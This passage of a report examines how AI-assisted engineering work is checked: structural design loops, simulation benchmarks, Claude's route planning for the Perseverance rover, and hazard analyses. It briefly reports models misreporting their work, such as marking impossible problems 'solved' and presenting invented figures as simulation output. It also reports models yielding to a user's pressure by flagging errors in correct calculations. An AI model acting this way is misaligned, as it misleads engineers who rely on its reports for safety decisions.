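| Span | 6 m | 9 m |
| Sag | 9.6 mm | 48.7 mm |
| Limit | 24 mm | 36 mm |
| Sag as a share of the limit | 40% | 135% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Sag increases with the fourth power of the span, so a beam that is 50% longer sags about five times as far, while the sag limit rises by only 50%. Every line of the 6 m calculation is correct, and a prover could confirm each one. The calculated sag is only 40% of the limit, so a reviewer who sees only the calculation has no reason to question it.

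The real beam would probably not collapse. If it is 300 mm deep, the bending stress reaches about 182 MPa, below the 235 MPa or more at which ordinary structural steel yields. But walls and finishes could crack, and checking only the beam's strength would not reveal the mistake.

### A design loop with three layers of checks

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that tries to catch errors at several points. A language model turns a plain request into a design. A finite-element program then calculates the forces and movements by dividing the structure into small pieces and solving the equations for all of them together. The language model never calculates these itself. The table lists the three layers of checks and what each would do with the misread beam.

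| Layer | What it checks | With the span misread as 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation engine | Ten standard problems, whose results must agree within 1% to 3% with textbook formulas or with separate software | Passes, because the engine analyses a 6 m beam correctly |
| Structural model | The structure has nodes, a support and loads; the user then looks at a drawing of it and confirms | Passes, unless the user notices the span |
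| Building code | Sag, stress and slenderness stay within limits, such as span/250 for simple beams | Passes, because 9.6 mm is less than 24 mm |

The second layer is meant to catch misreadings such as a wrong span, but its automatic checks are weak. For example, they require only one restraint against movement, while a flat structure needs at least three to stay in place. In practice, catching a misread span depends on the user looking at the drawing.

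If a design breaks a limit, the system gives the model the limit, the size of the violation and the direction in which to change the design. In one example, the sag is 21% too large, and the system suggests deepening the section or choosing a higher grade of material. A higher grade would not help with steel, because stronger grades are no stiffer than weaker ones. Trying one would waste a round but do no harm, since the system repeats the analysis after every change. After ten failed rounds, it stops and warns the user. A design that passes goes to a second loop, which looks for a better balance of safety, cost and efficiency.

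Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases (29 beams of three types, six trusses and nine frames), running each case ten times with DeepSeek V4. A single prompt to the model produced designs that met the building code in 56.8% of runs. Dividing the work among five agents without the repair loop did not change that rate, but adding the loop raised it to 98.6%. About six of the 440 runs failed, all on frames, because the loop can resize members but cannot rearrange them. The system flagged all of these failures. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 15 runs produced compliant designs.

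These results show that the loop works well for the errors it can detect. However, as in the FORGE experiments, the checker that guided the repairs also judged the results. The tests also replaced the user's confirmation with a script, so they don't show how often the model misreads a span or how often a user would notice. Luo and colleagues also tried 33 awkward requests, including ambiguous and contradictory ones. Three failed at first, but all 33 passed after fixes. Misreading a clear request is a different problem, because nothing prompts the model to ask a question.

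The loop also reduced the material by 5.8%, and the average of the lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. Using less material saves money, but it leaves less spare capacity to absorb mistakes in the inputs. If a loop trimmed the 6 m beam until it used 95% of its sag limit, the same beam across the true span of 9 m would sag 3.2 times as far as the rule allows.

### Simulations that run but are wrong

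*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) provides good evidence of how often language models describe the wrong system when a machine has moving parts. The models had to write simulations of mechanisms such as pendulums, slider-cranks and simple vehicles from written descriptions. A program compared each simulation with an expert's version, checking the connections between parts, properties such as mass and stiffness, and the resulting motion.

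The main test used 50 tasks with rigid parts, each with 20 sets of random values. On average, the eight best open-weight models produced no working simulation for 9.9% of tasks, and one that ran but was physically wrong for 17.1%.

| Model | No working simulation | Ran but wrong | Right | Share of all errors that were silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight best open-weight models, average | 9.9% | 17.1% | 73.0% | 63% |
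| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 86.0% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 91.4% | 97% |

The stronger models made fewer errors of both kinds, but nearly all their remaining errors were silent. About one error in three caused a crash with one of the open-weight models, compared with about one in 30 with Claude Opus 4.8. A simulation that runs without crashing is therefore poor evidence that a good model has represented the machine correctly.

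The middle column somewhat overstates the physical errors because it also counts simulations that moved exactly as the expert's did but differed in a recorded property, and cases where the model had failed the earlier step of choosing components from a list. For the open-weight models, the motion itself was wrong in about 12.6% of tasks.

Models did worse on tasks where parts could bend. Claude Opus 4.8 got 65.4% of these tasks right and GPT-5.2 got 59.6%, partly because one faulty part makes the whole machine fail. One task was to stand a table on the floor. Heights in the table's description were measured from the middle of the tabletop, so a model had to raise the table by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models added only the leg height, which left the feet below the floor.

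GPT-5.2 did much worse on building frames. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues had it write analysis scripts for 20 frames, ten times each. For OpenSees, a free analysis program, 51% of the scripts ran but only 18% gave the right forces, so about two in three of those that ran were wrong. In one frame, the middle bay had fewer storeys than its neighbours, and GPT-5.2 ran a beam across the gap.

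None of its scripts worked in SAP2000 or ETABS, two commercial programs with stricter file formats. For instance, SAP2000 rejects a file if a table in it is named "LOAD PATTERNS" instead of "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". These failures are visible, unlike the wrong OpenSees results. Gemini 3 Pro also failed on both programs. On OpenSees it was right 79% of the time, and every script that ran was correct.

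GPT-5.2's low score may be partly due to a lack of documentation, since Geng and colleagues, unlike Gerstmayr and colleagues, did not supply descriptions of the simulation software. Geng's team also built a system that gives smaller models the syntax rules and separates reading the problem from writing the script. This system was right in 98% to 100% of runs on all three programs.

### How near-expert scores arise

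These results seem hard to reconcile with those in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, early 2026), which tested seven models on more than 5,000 questions from nine engineering fields. GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5, and the paper describes the best models as near-expert.

But GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and three other language models graded the results. No person verified the answer key. Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the key affect all models equally. This argument supports ranking the models against each other, but not comparing them with experts. They also estimate that at most about 1.7% of the reference answers are wrong, because the best models rarely scored badly against them. That estimate assumes that a good model would disagree with a wrong answer, but Kim and colleagues found that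 accurate models often make the same errors, so the true error rate could be higher.

The tasks also differ in how much a small mistake matters. A written answer can contain one and still earn four points out of five, but a single misplaced beam makes a simulation give the wrong forces. Naser and colleagues warn against using the scores to claim safety certification.

Human-written answer keys also contain errors, which can make models look worse than they are. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best commercial model exposed about as many human mistakes in their rigid-body tasks as it made. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) reports that benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the apparent model errors that experts audited. A fair test of engineering work therefore needs an answer key that independent solvers have checked.

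### Impossible problems and revised drawings

Two benchmarks from October 2026 have such keys, and the newest models do very well on their ordinary problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, report that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 52 standard mechanics problems. Seven of the 14 models tested solved at least 22 of 25 harder ones.

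Yang and Wang also made 30 problems impossible to solve by changing one value or assumption in each. In one, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Heavy loads toward the right should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading that puts it 2.84 mm lower than before. The right response is to report that the problem cannot be solved. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did this for all 30 problems, while the older Opus 4.8 did it for only seven.

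Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 of their 90 chances. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original "solved". Five of these replies mentioned the correction only in the accompanying text, so software that read only the structured result would have passed the number on without a warning. Eight replies ignored the gauge. On a real site, the gauge might be right and the assumptions about the ground wrong, and the model would then have discarded the only measurement that revealed the error.

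A model can catch this kind of misreading only if it conflicts with other information in the problem. A 6 m beam is possible, so the misread span would pass unless the drawing also gave a dimension such as the total length of the building. Engineers can make misreadings easier to catch by supplying such redundant dimensions and having a program check that they add up.

The other benchmark, *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can review someone else's calculation. It gave 13 models 200 truss problems with drawings. The models solved 64.5% to 97.0% of them and found 90.4% to 100% of the errors planted in students' solutions. But when a simulated student insisted that a correct solution was wrong, models rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. This rejection rate is similar to b, the share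 of right answers that a review spoils. If an engineer demands that a model find the mistake in a correct calculation, the model may therefore report one that doesn't exist. The benchmark did not include a neutral question about correct work, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the student's pressure.

Revising an existing design remains difficult even for the latest models. *CivilCADBench* (November 2026) tests whether models update civil engineering drawings correctly after a design change. Of the values that should have changed, GPT-6 Astra updated 48% correctly, left 18% unchanged, and got the other 34% wrong or omitted them. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well. GPT-5.6 Sol left 34% unchanged but had a higher average score per page than either model, because most of a page stays the same after a design change. Copying the old page unchanged also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra.

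An outdated value is a silent error, like a misread span. If an architect lengthens a bay from 6 m to 9 m but the drawing still shows the beam sized for 6 m, the drawing looks finished, and the beam was correct before the change.

### What a prover could check

A prover could establish much of the beam calculation. Simple beam theory gives the sag at a distance x from one end as

y(x) = wx(L³ − 2Lx² + x³) / (24EI)

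A prover can confirm that the fourth derivative of the sag is w/(EI), as the theory requires, and that the sag and the bending moment are both zero at each support. Setting x to L/2 then gives the formula for the sag in the middle. A prover can also check the units and show that 9.6 mm is below the limit. For larger structures, it could bound the rounding error and the error from dividing the structure into pieces.

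Proving the result for a range of spans would be more useful than proving it for one. With this load and this beam, the sag stays within the limit for every span up to 8.1 m. If the certificate stated that condition, a reviewer could compare it with the drawing, a builder could check it with a tape measure, and either could notice that the 9 m span is too long.

| Part of the work | What can settle it |
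|---|---|
| Algebra, units and arithmetic | A prover |
| Error in the numerical solution | A prover, using error bounds |
| A clause of the building code | A prover, after an engineer has confirmed that the clause applies and that its formal version is right |
| Dimensions and material properties | Measurements, test certificates and laboratory tests |
| Soil | Boreholes and load tests, with judgement about the ground between them |
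| Loads | Records and building codes, with judgement about future use |
| Choice of model | An engineer's judgement, sometimes with a load test |

The choice of model can matter as much as the span. The formula assumes that the ends of the beam can rotate freely on their supports. If the connections prevented all rotation, the sag would be one fifth as large, and the 9 m beam would pass at 9.7 mm. Real connections fall between these two cases. A prover can verify either calculation but cannot determine how stiff a particular bolted joint is. Simulators that check a vehicle's planned route depend on similar assumptions about the physical world.

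Failure probability calculations depend even more on such choices. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system in which language models set up the problem and ordinary solvers produce every number. On 20 problems, the system's median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the language model answered directly. In one direct answer, the model presented its figures as simulation output, although it could not run simulations.

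The solver's numbers can still be wrong if the model chooses an unsuitable method. For a bridge girder, the model chose a fast method that assumes a flat boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The boundary was strongly curved, so the method gave a failure probability of about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 40. The program reported no error. Repeating the analysis with random sampling, which doesn't assume a flat boundary, would have exposed the mistake.

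A second method would not reveal a wrong assumption about the loads, because both methods would use it. In another of the problems, a steel column carries a load that averages 1,000 kN, with a standard deviation of 200 kN. Jeon and colleagues specify a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for extreme loads, and the column's probability of failure is about 1 in 250. With a normal distribution of the same average and spread, it would be roughly 1 in 4,000. Both calculations are valid, but they differ in how likely they make very heavy loads, and few buildings have records long enough to show how often those occur.

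## Route plans for the Perseverance Mars rover

The people who drive NASA's Perseverance rover can't go to the site to check a measurement, so they have to plan each drive from images. A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so they also can't steer the rover as it moves. They send it a list of waypoints, which are fixed locations where it starts a new set of instructions, and see the result later. A mistake can't hurt anyone, but it can end the mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand and never got out.

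In December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, let Anthropic's model Claude choose the waypoints for two drives. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world.

### How Claude planned the routes

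Human drivers usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Like them, Claude worked from slopes in a digital elevation map and images from HiRISE, a camera on a satellite orbiting Mars. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticized its own route and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from earlier Mars rovers. NASA's published image of the second route has only seven waypoints, about one every 35 metres, so a single waypoint must have covered several segments.

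Anthropic does not report how many rounds of self-critique Claude did or what they changed, and nobody drove the unrevised route for comparison. The drives therefore provide no evidence that the self-critique helped. In experiments, the effect of self-critique varies widely from task to task. Self-critique could plausibly catch a waypoint placed in a boulder field that Claude had already identified, but not a hazard missing from the images.

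### The simulation and the drivers' changes

JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a rover reports about itself. JPL says it did this to ensure that the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Passing these checks therefore meant that the software could carry out the commands, that they should take the rover where the planners intended, and that the route avoided the known hazards.

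The 500,000 figure counts variables, not tests. They all describe one route, so one wrong assumption about the ground can make many of them wrong at once. If the simulation models loose sand as firm soil, the virtual wheels grip, and the rover's simulated position, speed and motor currents all look normal.

The drivers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Anthropic describes one, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Claude had not seen the images from the rover's cameras, which showed the ripples more clearly and led the drivers to divide the route more precisely there. Further self-critique could not have given Claude that information, but the images might have.

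According to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the drivers also planned the start of the second drive themselves, using images of the ground ahead. JPL therefore overstates the AI's role when it says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners." The rover's own software executed the drive, although Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) says the AI did.

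### Protection during the drive

Between waypoints, the rover can choose its own path with a system called AutoNav. It builds a height map from pairs of camera images and compares possible paths across it. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* puts its range at up to 50 feet (15 metres). An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths AutoNav compared on 10 December. AutoNav could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones", areas marked on the map before the drive.

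Suppose Claude had placed a waypoint behind a row of rocks too small to see in orbital images, which have a resolution of 25 cm at best. AutoNav would probably detect the rocks and look for a way around them, and the rover would stop if it found none. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes most such stops as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. The bad waypoint would lead to a detour or some lost driving time, but not the loss of the rover. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) describes a similar detour in 2023, when the rover drove 759 metres to cover 520 because of rocks missing from the orbital images.

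This protection depends on the driving mode. Farkas (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*, attributes more than 90% of the rover's distance to AutoNav. But Verma and colleagues' figure of over 90% includes drives in which the rover mapped the ground without using the map to avoid hazards. Figures in *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) show that the rover could steer around hazards for about 75% of its distance up to December 2025. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth. A bad waypoint would be much more dangerous in that mode.

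AutoNav also judges ground mainly by its shape, as Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, and ground with a safe shape can still be slippery. The rover measures slip by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far its cameras show it has moved. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but the rover moves only 4, the slip is 60%. The rover can stop when slip passes a limit, but by then it is already on the soft ground.

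Human planners have made this mistake too. In autumn 2024, they expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and many drives stopped early. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so the wheels turned about 17 metres for every metre gained, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there. In 2023, two steering motors stalled against mostly buried rocks, which Verma and colleagues compare to icebergs.

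| Problem with a route | First check likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| A command that the flight software can't carry out | Simulation |
| A slope that is too steep on the height map | Simulation |
| Sand ripples that are clear only from the ground | Drivers |
| A boulder missing from all the images | AutoNav |
| Loose sand that looks firm | Slip measurement, once the rover is on the sand |
| A mostly buried rock | Motor protection, once a wheel hits the rock |

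### One plan or every possible input

Running one route through a simulator is like testing the cooling-valve program with one input. It is more useful for a route, though, because the rover will drive that route only once and the planners know exactly which commands they will send. But they don't know every detail of the ground, such as how soft it is and where the small rocks are, and a single simulation tries only one version of it.

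Engineers can cover more possibilities by running many simulations with random variations. Perseverance landed with AutoNav limited to slopes of 16 degrees, and for two months in 2024 the ground was too steep or too rocky for AutoNav to be useful. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports that JPL ran thousands of randomized simulations before raising the limit to 24 degrees. Even thousands of runs can miss a rare problem. If one set of conditions in 10,000 causes a failure, 3,000 random runs have a 74% chance of missing it.

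A proof could show that AutoNav never chooses a path outside the keep-in zones, whatever waypoints the rover receives. Engineers would have to prove this only once for each version of the software, and it would hold whether a person or a model wrote the waypoints. The proof would not show that the zones themselves were safe. If the same model drew both the zones and the route, one misread image could cause errors in both.

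A more ambitious theorem might be that the rover completes a route safely if the true height of the ground is within 10 cm of the map everywhere and slip stays below 50%. That would cover infinitely many versions of the ground, but the proof would not protect the rover in places like Midtoya, where it would still be valid but its precondition fails. Checking the precondition on Mars often means driving onto the ground. Neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions a proof of either kind for the December drives.

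### Two successes and the failure rate

Both drives succeeded, but two successes are almost no evidence of a low failure rate. The calculation behind the failure-free hours for each safety integrity level works for drives too. If each drive fails independently with probability p, the chance that n drives all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with n successes at 95% confidence:

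p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Drives without a failure | Approximate limit, 3/n | Exact limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no use (150%) | 78% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Two successes are therefore consistent with a planner that fails on three drives out of four. Probably nobody at JPL believes Claude is that unreliable, but their confidence has to come from the simulation, the review and AutoNav rather than from two drives.

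Counting segments of the route instead of whole drives doesn't help. The rover safely crossed all of the roughly 46 ten-metre segments in the two drives, which limits the failure rate to 6.3% per segment. But an average drive has 23 segments, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in a drive is again 78%.

Perseverance may never drive far enough to show that Claude's route plans are highly reliable. The rover had driven 45 km by October 2026, and JPL has requalified it for a total of 100 km. If Claude planned the remaining 55 km in drives as long as the first two, it would plan about 240 drives. Even if none failed, that record would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. A single failure could also end the trial if it were serious enough.

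The formula also holds only if future drives resemble past ones. An average success rate can be misleading when failures are concentrated in one place. The system that tracks the rover's movement from camera images has worked 99.83% of the time, but 42% of its failures occurred on one 75-metre stretch of featureless ground, less than 0.2% of the total distance. The two AI-planned drives took place two days apart on the rim of the same crater, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of terrain.

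They also tested Claude, the drivers and AutoNav together. To assess Claude alone, engineers could have it plan routes for hundreds of past drives and ask drivers to look for dangerous waypoints, without telling them which routes were Claude's. Chiu and colleagues have already assembled images and slip measurements from about 500 Martian days of driving. If Claude planned one route for each day and none was dangerous, the limit on its rate of dangerous routes would be 0.6%. But slip measurements exist only for ground the rover crossed, so the drivers would have to judge any other ground by eye.

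### Since December 2025

Loupia's article from August 2026 mentions no AI-planned drives beyond the first two. In October, Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, said the team was still exploring how generative AI could propose ways to steer AutoNav along a longer strategic path. The model would set the general direction, and AutoNav would deal with individual rocks.

JPL has a practical reason to keep using Claude. Its engineers estimate that Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes, according to Anthropic, which has an interest in a favourable figure. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill, and because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. But the drivers' review was the check that led to the change at the sand ripples, so shortening it to save time would be risky.

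Better information about the ground may help more than a better planner. Chiu and colleagues trained a model on the rover's own driving record to predict slip from images. The model classifies ground as risky if the predicted slip is high or very uncertain. They have combined it with AutoNav on a test rover on Earth. On Martian data, it ranked a bad patch of ground as worse than a good one about 87% of the time, which is useful as a warning but not enough to rule out a sand trap.

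The rover can also now find its own position on an orbital map, which matters because Claude chose its waypoints on images taken from orbit. Perseverance first did this in full in February 2026, using a processor with faulty memory. The rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 cm. This check works well against random memory faults, which are unlikely to produce the same wrong position twice. It would not reveal an error in the map, since every run uses the same map.

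## Hazard analyses and a nuclear licence application

Engineers have to think of a hazard before anyone can simulate it or prove that software avoids it. They do this in meetings and record the results in prose and tables. A reviewer can find a wrong number in the document, but an overlooked hazard doesn't appear there, and everything else in the document may still be correct.

### Software that did what its requirements said

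The British study that traced 44% of control-system incidents to the specification covered only 34 incidents. The true share could therefore be from about 27% to 62%, but even the low end is substantial.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an error of this kind. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

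The software did what Boeing had specified. In simplified form, the requirement was that the computer lower the nose if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the sensor showed too steep an angle. A prover would have accepted code that did this for every possible reading, including false ones.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counter it. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included a failed sensor. Such a failure also sets off stall and airspeed warnings, so the accident crews faced several alarms at once, unlike the pilots in the tests.

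### Four questions about each command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous requirements before an accident does. Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the 27-version programming experiment, developed the approach behind it. Older methods mostly ask which part might break. STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*

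An analyst starts by listing the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what information comes back. Next, the analyst asks four questions about every command and turns each answer that reveals a danger into a design constraint. For MCAS, the command is to lower the nose, and the hazard is that the aircraft dives toward the ground or stalls.

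| When is the command dangerous? | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| When the computer doesn't give it | The aircraft is about to stall | Lower the nose when a stall is near |
| When the computer gives it | The aircraft is flying normally, but a sensor has failed | Compare both sensors first |
| When it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilots have just raised the nose again | Don't repeat the command after the pilots counter it |
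| When it stops too soon or lasts too long | The nose-down force exceeds what the pilots can overcome | Never exceed the force that the pilots can overcome |

Boeing's redesign of MCAS met the last three constraints. These constraints would have been harder to write before the two crashes, when an analyst would have had to imagine the failed sensor, the alarms and the pilots' reactions.

The work is also long and repetitive. In Tetteh and colleagues' tests, language models listed between 45 and 183 dangerous commands for each system. Somebody has to identify the constraints before a model can help engineers translate them into formal requirements, as SpecVerify does.

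### Models' hazard lists and experts' lists

Models can find hazards that experts have missed. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied software that plans radiotherapy. Two earlier expert analyses had listed 68 and 290 ways its use could go wrong. The team asked four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for more. The models proposed 190, of which the experts rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant. Another 67 were duplicates, which left 79 new hazards.

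The experts scored each of the 79 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, from 1 to 10, and multiplied the three scores. Three exceeded the high-risk threshold of 125. The highest score, 360 (8 × 5 × 9), was for hospital staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. The models' own scores were a poor guide to priority, averaging 110 compared with the experts' 36.

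False entries were far more common in a test on a chemical-process diagram. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers go through a plant's pipes and vessels and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high or stopped. The models' worksheets scored over 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A scenario can use the right words and still get the cause and effect wrong. The models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

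More recent models still had trouble judging how serious a hazard is. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from car makers' hazard analyses, all about a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. Each case describes a traffic situation. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to describe what could happen and rate the risk by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily the driver could regain control. These three ratings determine whether the hazard needs an integrity level and, if so, which one, from A to D.

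The models nearly always identified who was in danger but were much worse at explaining how the danger would arise, with a best score of 0.20 out of 1. A common fault was omitting an important detail of the situation. The best score on integrity levels was 0.26 out of 1, with each level weighted equally. Two engineers who reviewed the cases separately agreed on about 90% of their annotations.

The most dangerous error is to decide that a hazard needs no integrity level when it does, because engineers may then give it no special protection. The models made this error for 14.9% of the hazards that needed a level. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the rate rose to 41.0%. The same instruction raised the overall accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 24% to 53%. Accuracy and dangerous errors can rise together because "no level needed" is often the right answer,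 so a model that gives it more often can be right more often overall while missing more hazards that need a level.

Results with STPA are mixed. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not reason about the system as a whole or build on their own earlier answers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when software divides the analysis into separate tasks. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) compares ChatGPT's analysis of a satellite with one by experts. The experts' hazards included exposing people to radiation or toxic emissions, and ChatGPT missed some of the experts' entries in every attempt.

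Most of these studies provide more evidence about false entries than about missed hazards. An expert can reject a bad entry by reading it, but counting missed hazards requires a complete list for comparison. The experts' own lists are also incomplete, since the models found at least 79 failure modes that were missing from the two radiotherapy analyses.

### Why no prover can certify a complete list

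A complete hazard list would have an entry for every way the system could cause harm. To prove a list complete, a prover would need a formal description of all those ways. It could then check that each has an entry, but somebody would still have to show that the description left nothing out, which is the original problem again.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and STPA question. The language model has to fill each slot with a dangerous command or explain why none applies. With five controllers, four commands per controller and four STPA questions, there are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 slots, and the program can mechanically confirm that none is empty.

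But the language model also draws the control structure from which the program creates the slots. If the model leaves out a controller, the program creates no slots for it, and the analysis still passes. For example, investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's sensor. An analysis that included only the flight computer and the pilots could fill every slot without covering the repair shop.

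In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) points out more generally that nobody can verify completeness before a system enters service, because some failures come to light only through incidents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which concerns medical devices, therefore aims only to find more of the hazards and show reviewers where uncertainty remains.

Engineers can at least estimate how many hazards are missing by comparing two lists made separately, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ valid hazards, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

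N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose experts list 40 hazards, a model lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The model found half of the experts' hazards. If it also found half of the hazards the experts missed, its 30 are half the total, so there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten hazards are on neither list.

This method works only if the two lists are independent. Models learn from documents that experts wrote, so models and experts are likely to overlook the same hazards, and the estimate will then be too low. Another 40 hazards too unusual for either to think of would not change the lists or the estimate. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

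### How a draft can narrow the search

A model's list may also affect which hazards people look for. Siddique describes several ways this could happen when engineers start from a model's draft. They may adopt its categories and find it harder to think of hazards that don't fit them. They may spend most of their time checking the listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones. If they think of a new hazard, they may doubt it because it isn't in the draft. Managers who have seen the model finish in minutes may allow less time for the work.

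Suppose an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards and a model would find 50%, independently of each other. If they work separately and combine their lists, they miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of the hazards and find the other 85%.

Now suppose the engineer starts from the model's draft. The draft's categories reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards to 80% of what it was. The engineer spends only 40% of the effort looking for new hazards, and discards a fifth of those found because of doubt. The engineer's own search then finds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 18% of the hazards. Adding the model's list brings the total to 59%, less than the engineer would have found alone.

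The reduction to 40% assumes that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, a share that Siddique estimated rather than measured. The real loss is probably smaller, because people tend to find the most obvious hazards early in a search. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability, but those consultants were not analysing hazards.

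In any case, engineers can remedy this with little effort by writing their own list before they see the model's, then asking the model what they missed. Nair and colleagues' study followed roughly this order, since the expert analyses came first.

### 208 pages in a day

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had written 208 pages of a nuclear licence application in one day. A team of people would normally need four to six weeks. The tool, Gordian, comes from the company Everstar and runs on Microsoft's cloud. The Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part.

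Gordian converted an existing preliminary safety analysis from the department's format to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It did not analyse a reactor from scratch. The department has its own safety reviews for experimental reactors, while commercial reactors need a licence from the NRC, which expects differently organized documents. The reactor in the analysis was a generic gas-cooled design that nobody plans to build.

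Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that Gordian produced chapter 5 of an application. The tool retrieved and cited passages from federal regulations, NRC records and three safety analyses that experts had written. Experts had also written instructions for each step, which required a citation for every claim and included routines for the tool to check its own work.

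According to the department, Gordian has physics and engineering tools that ensure its output is "computed and verified, not inferred", but the department does not identify any calculation that Gordian performed or explain what verified the results. Most of the work that the department and Nuclear News describe is retrieval and rewriting.

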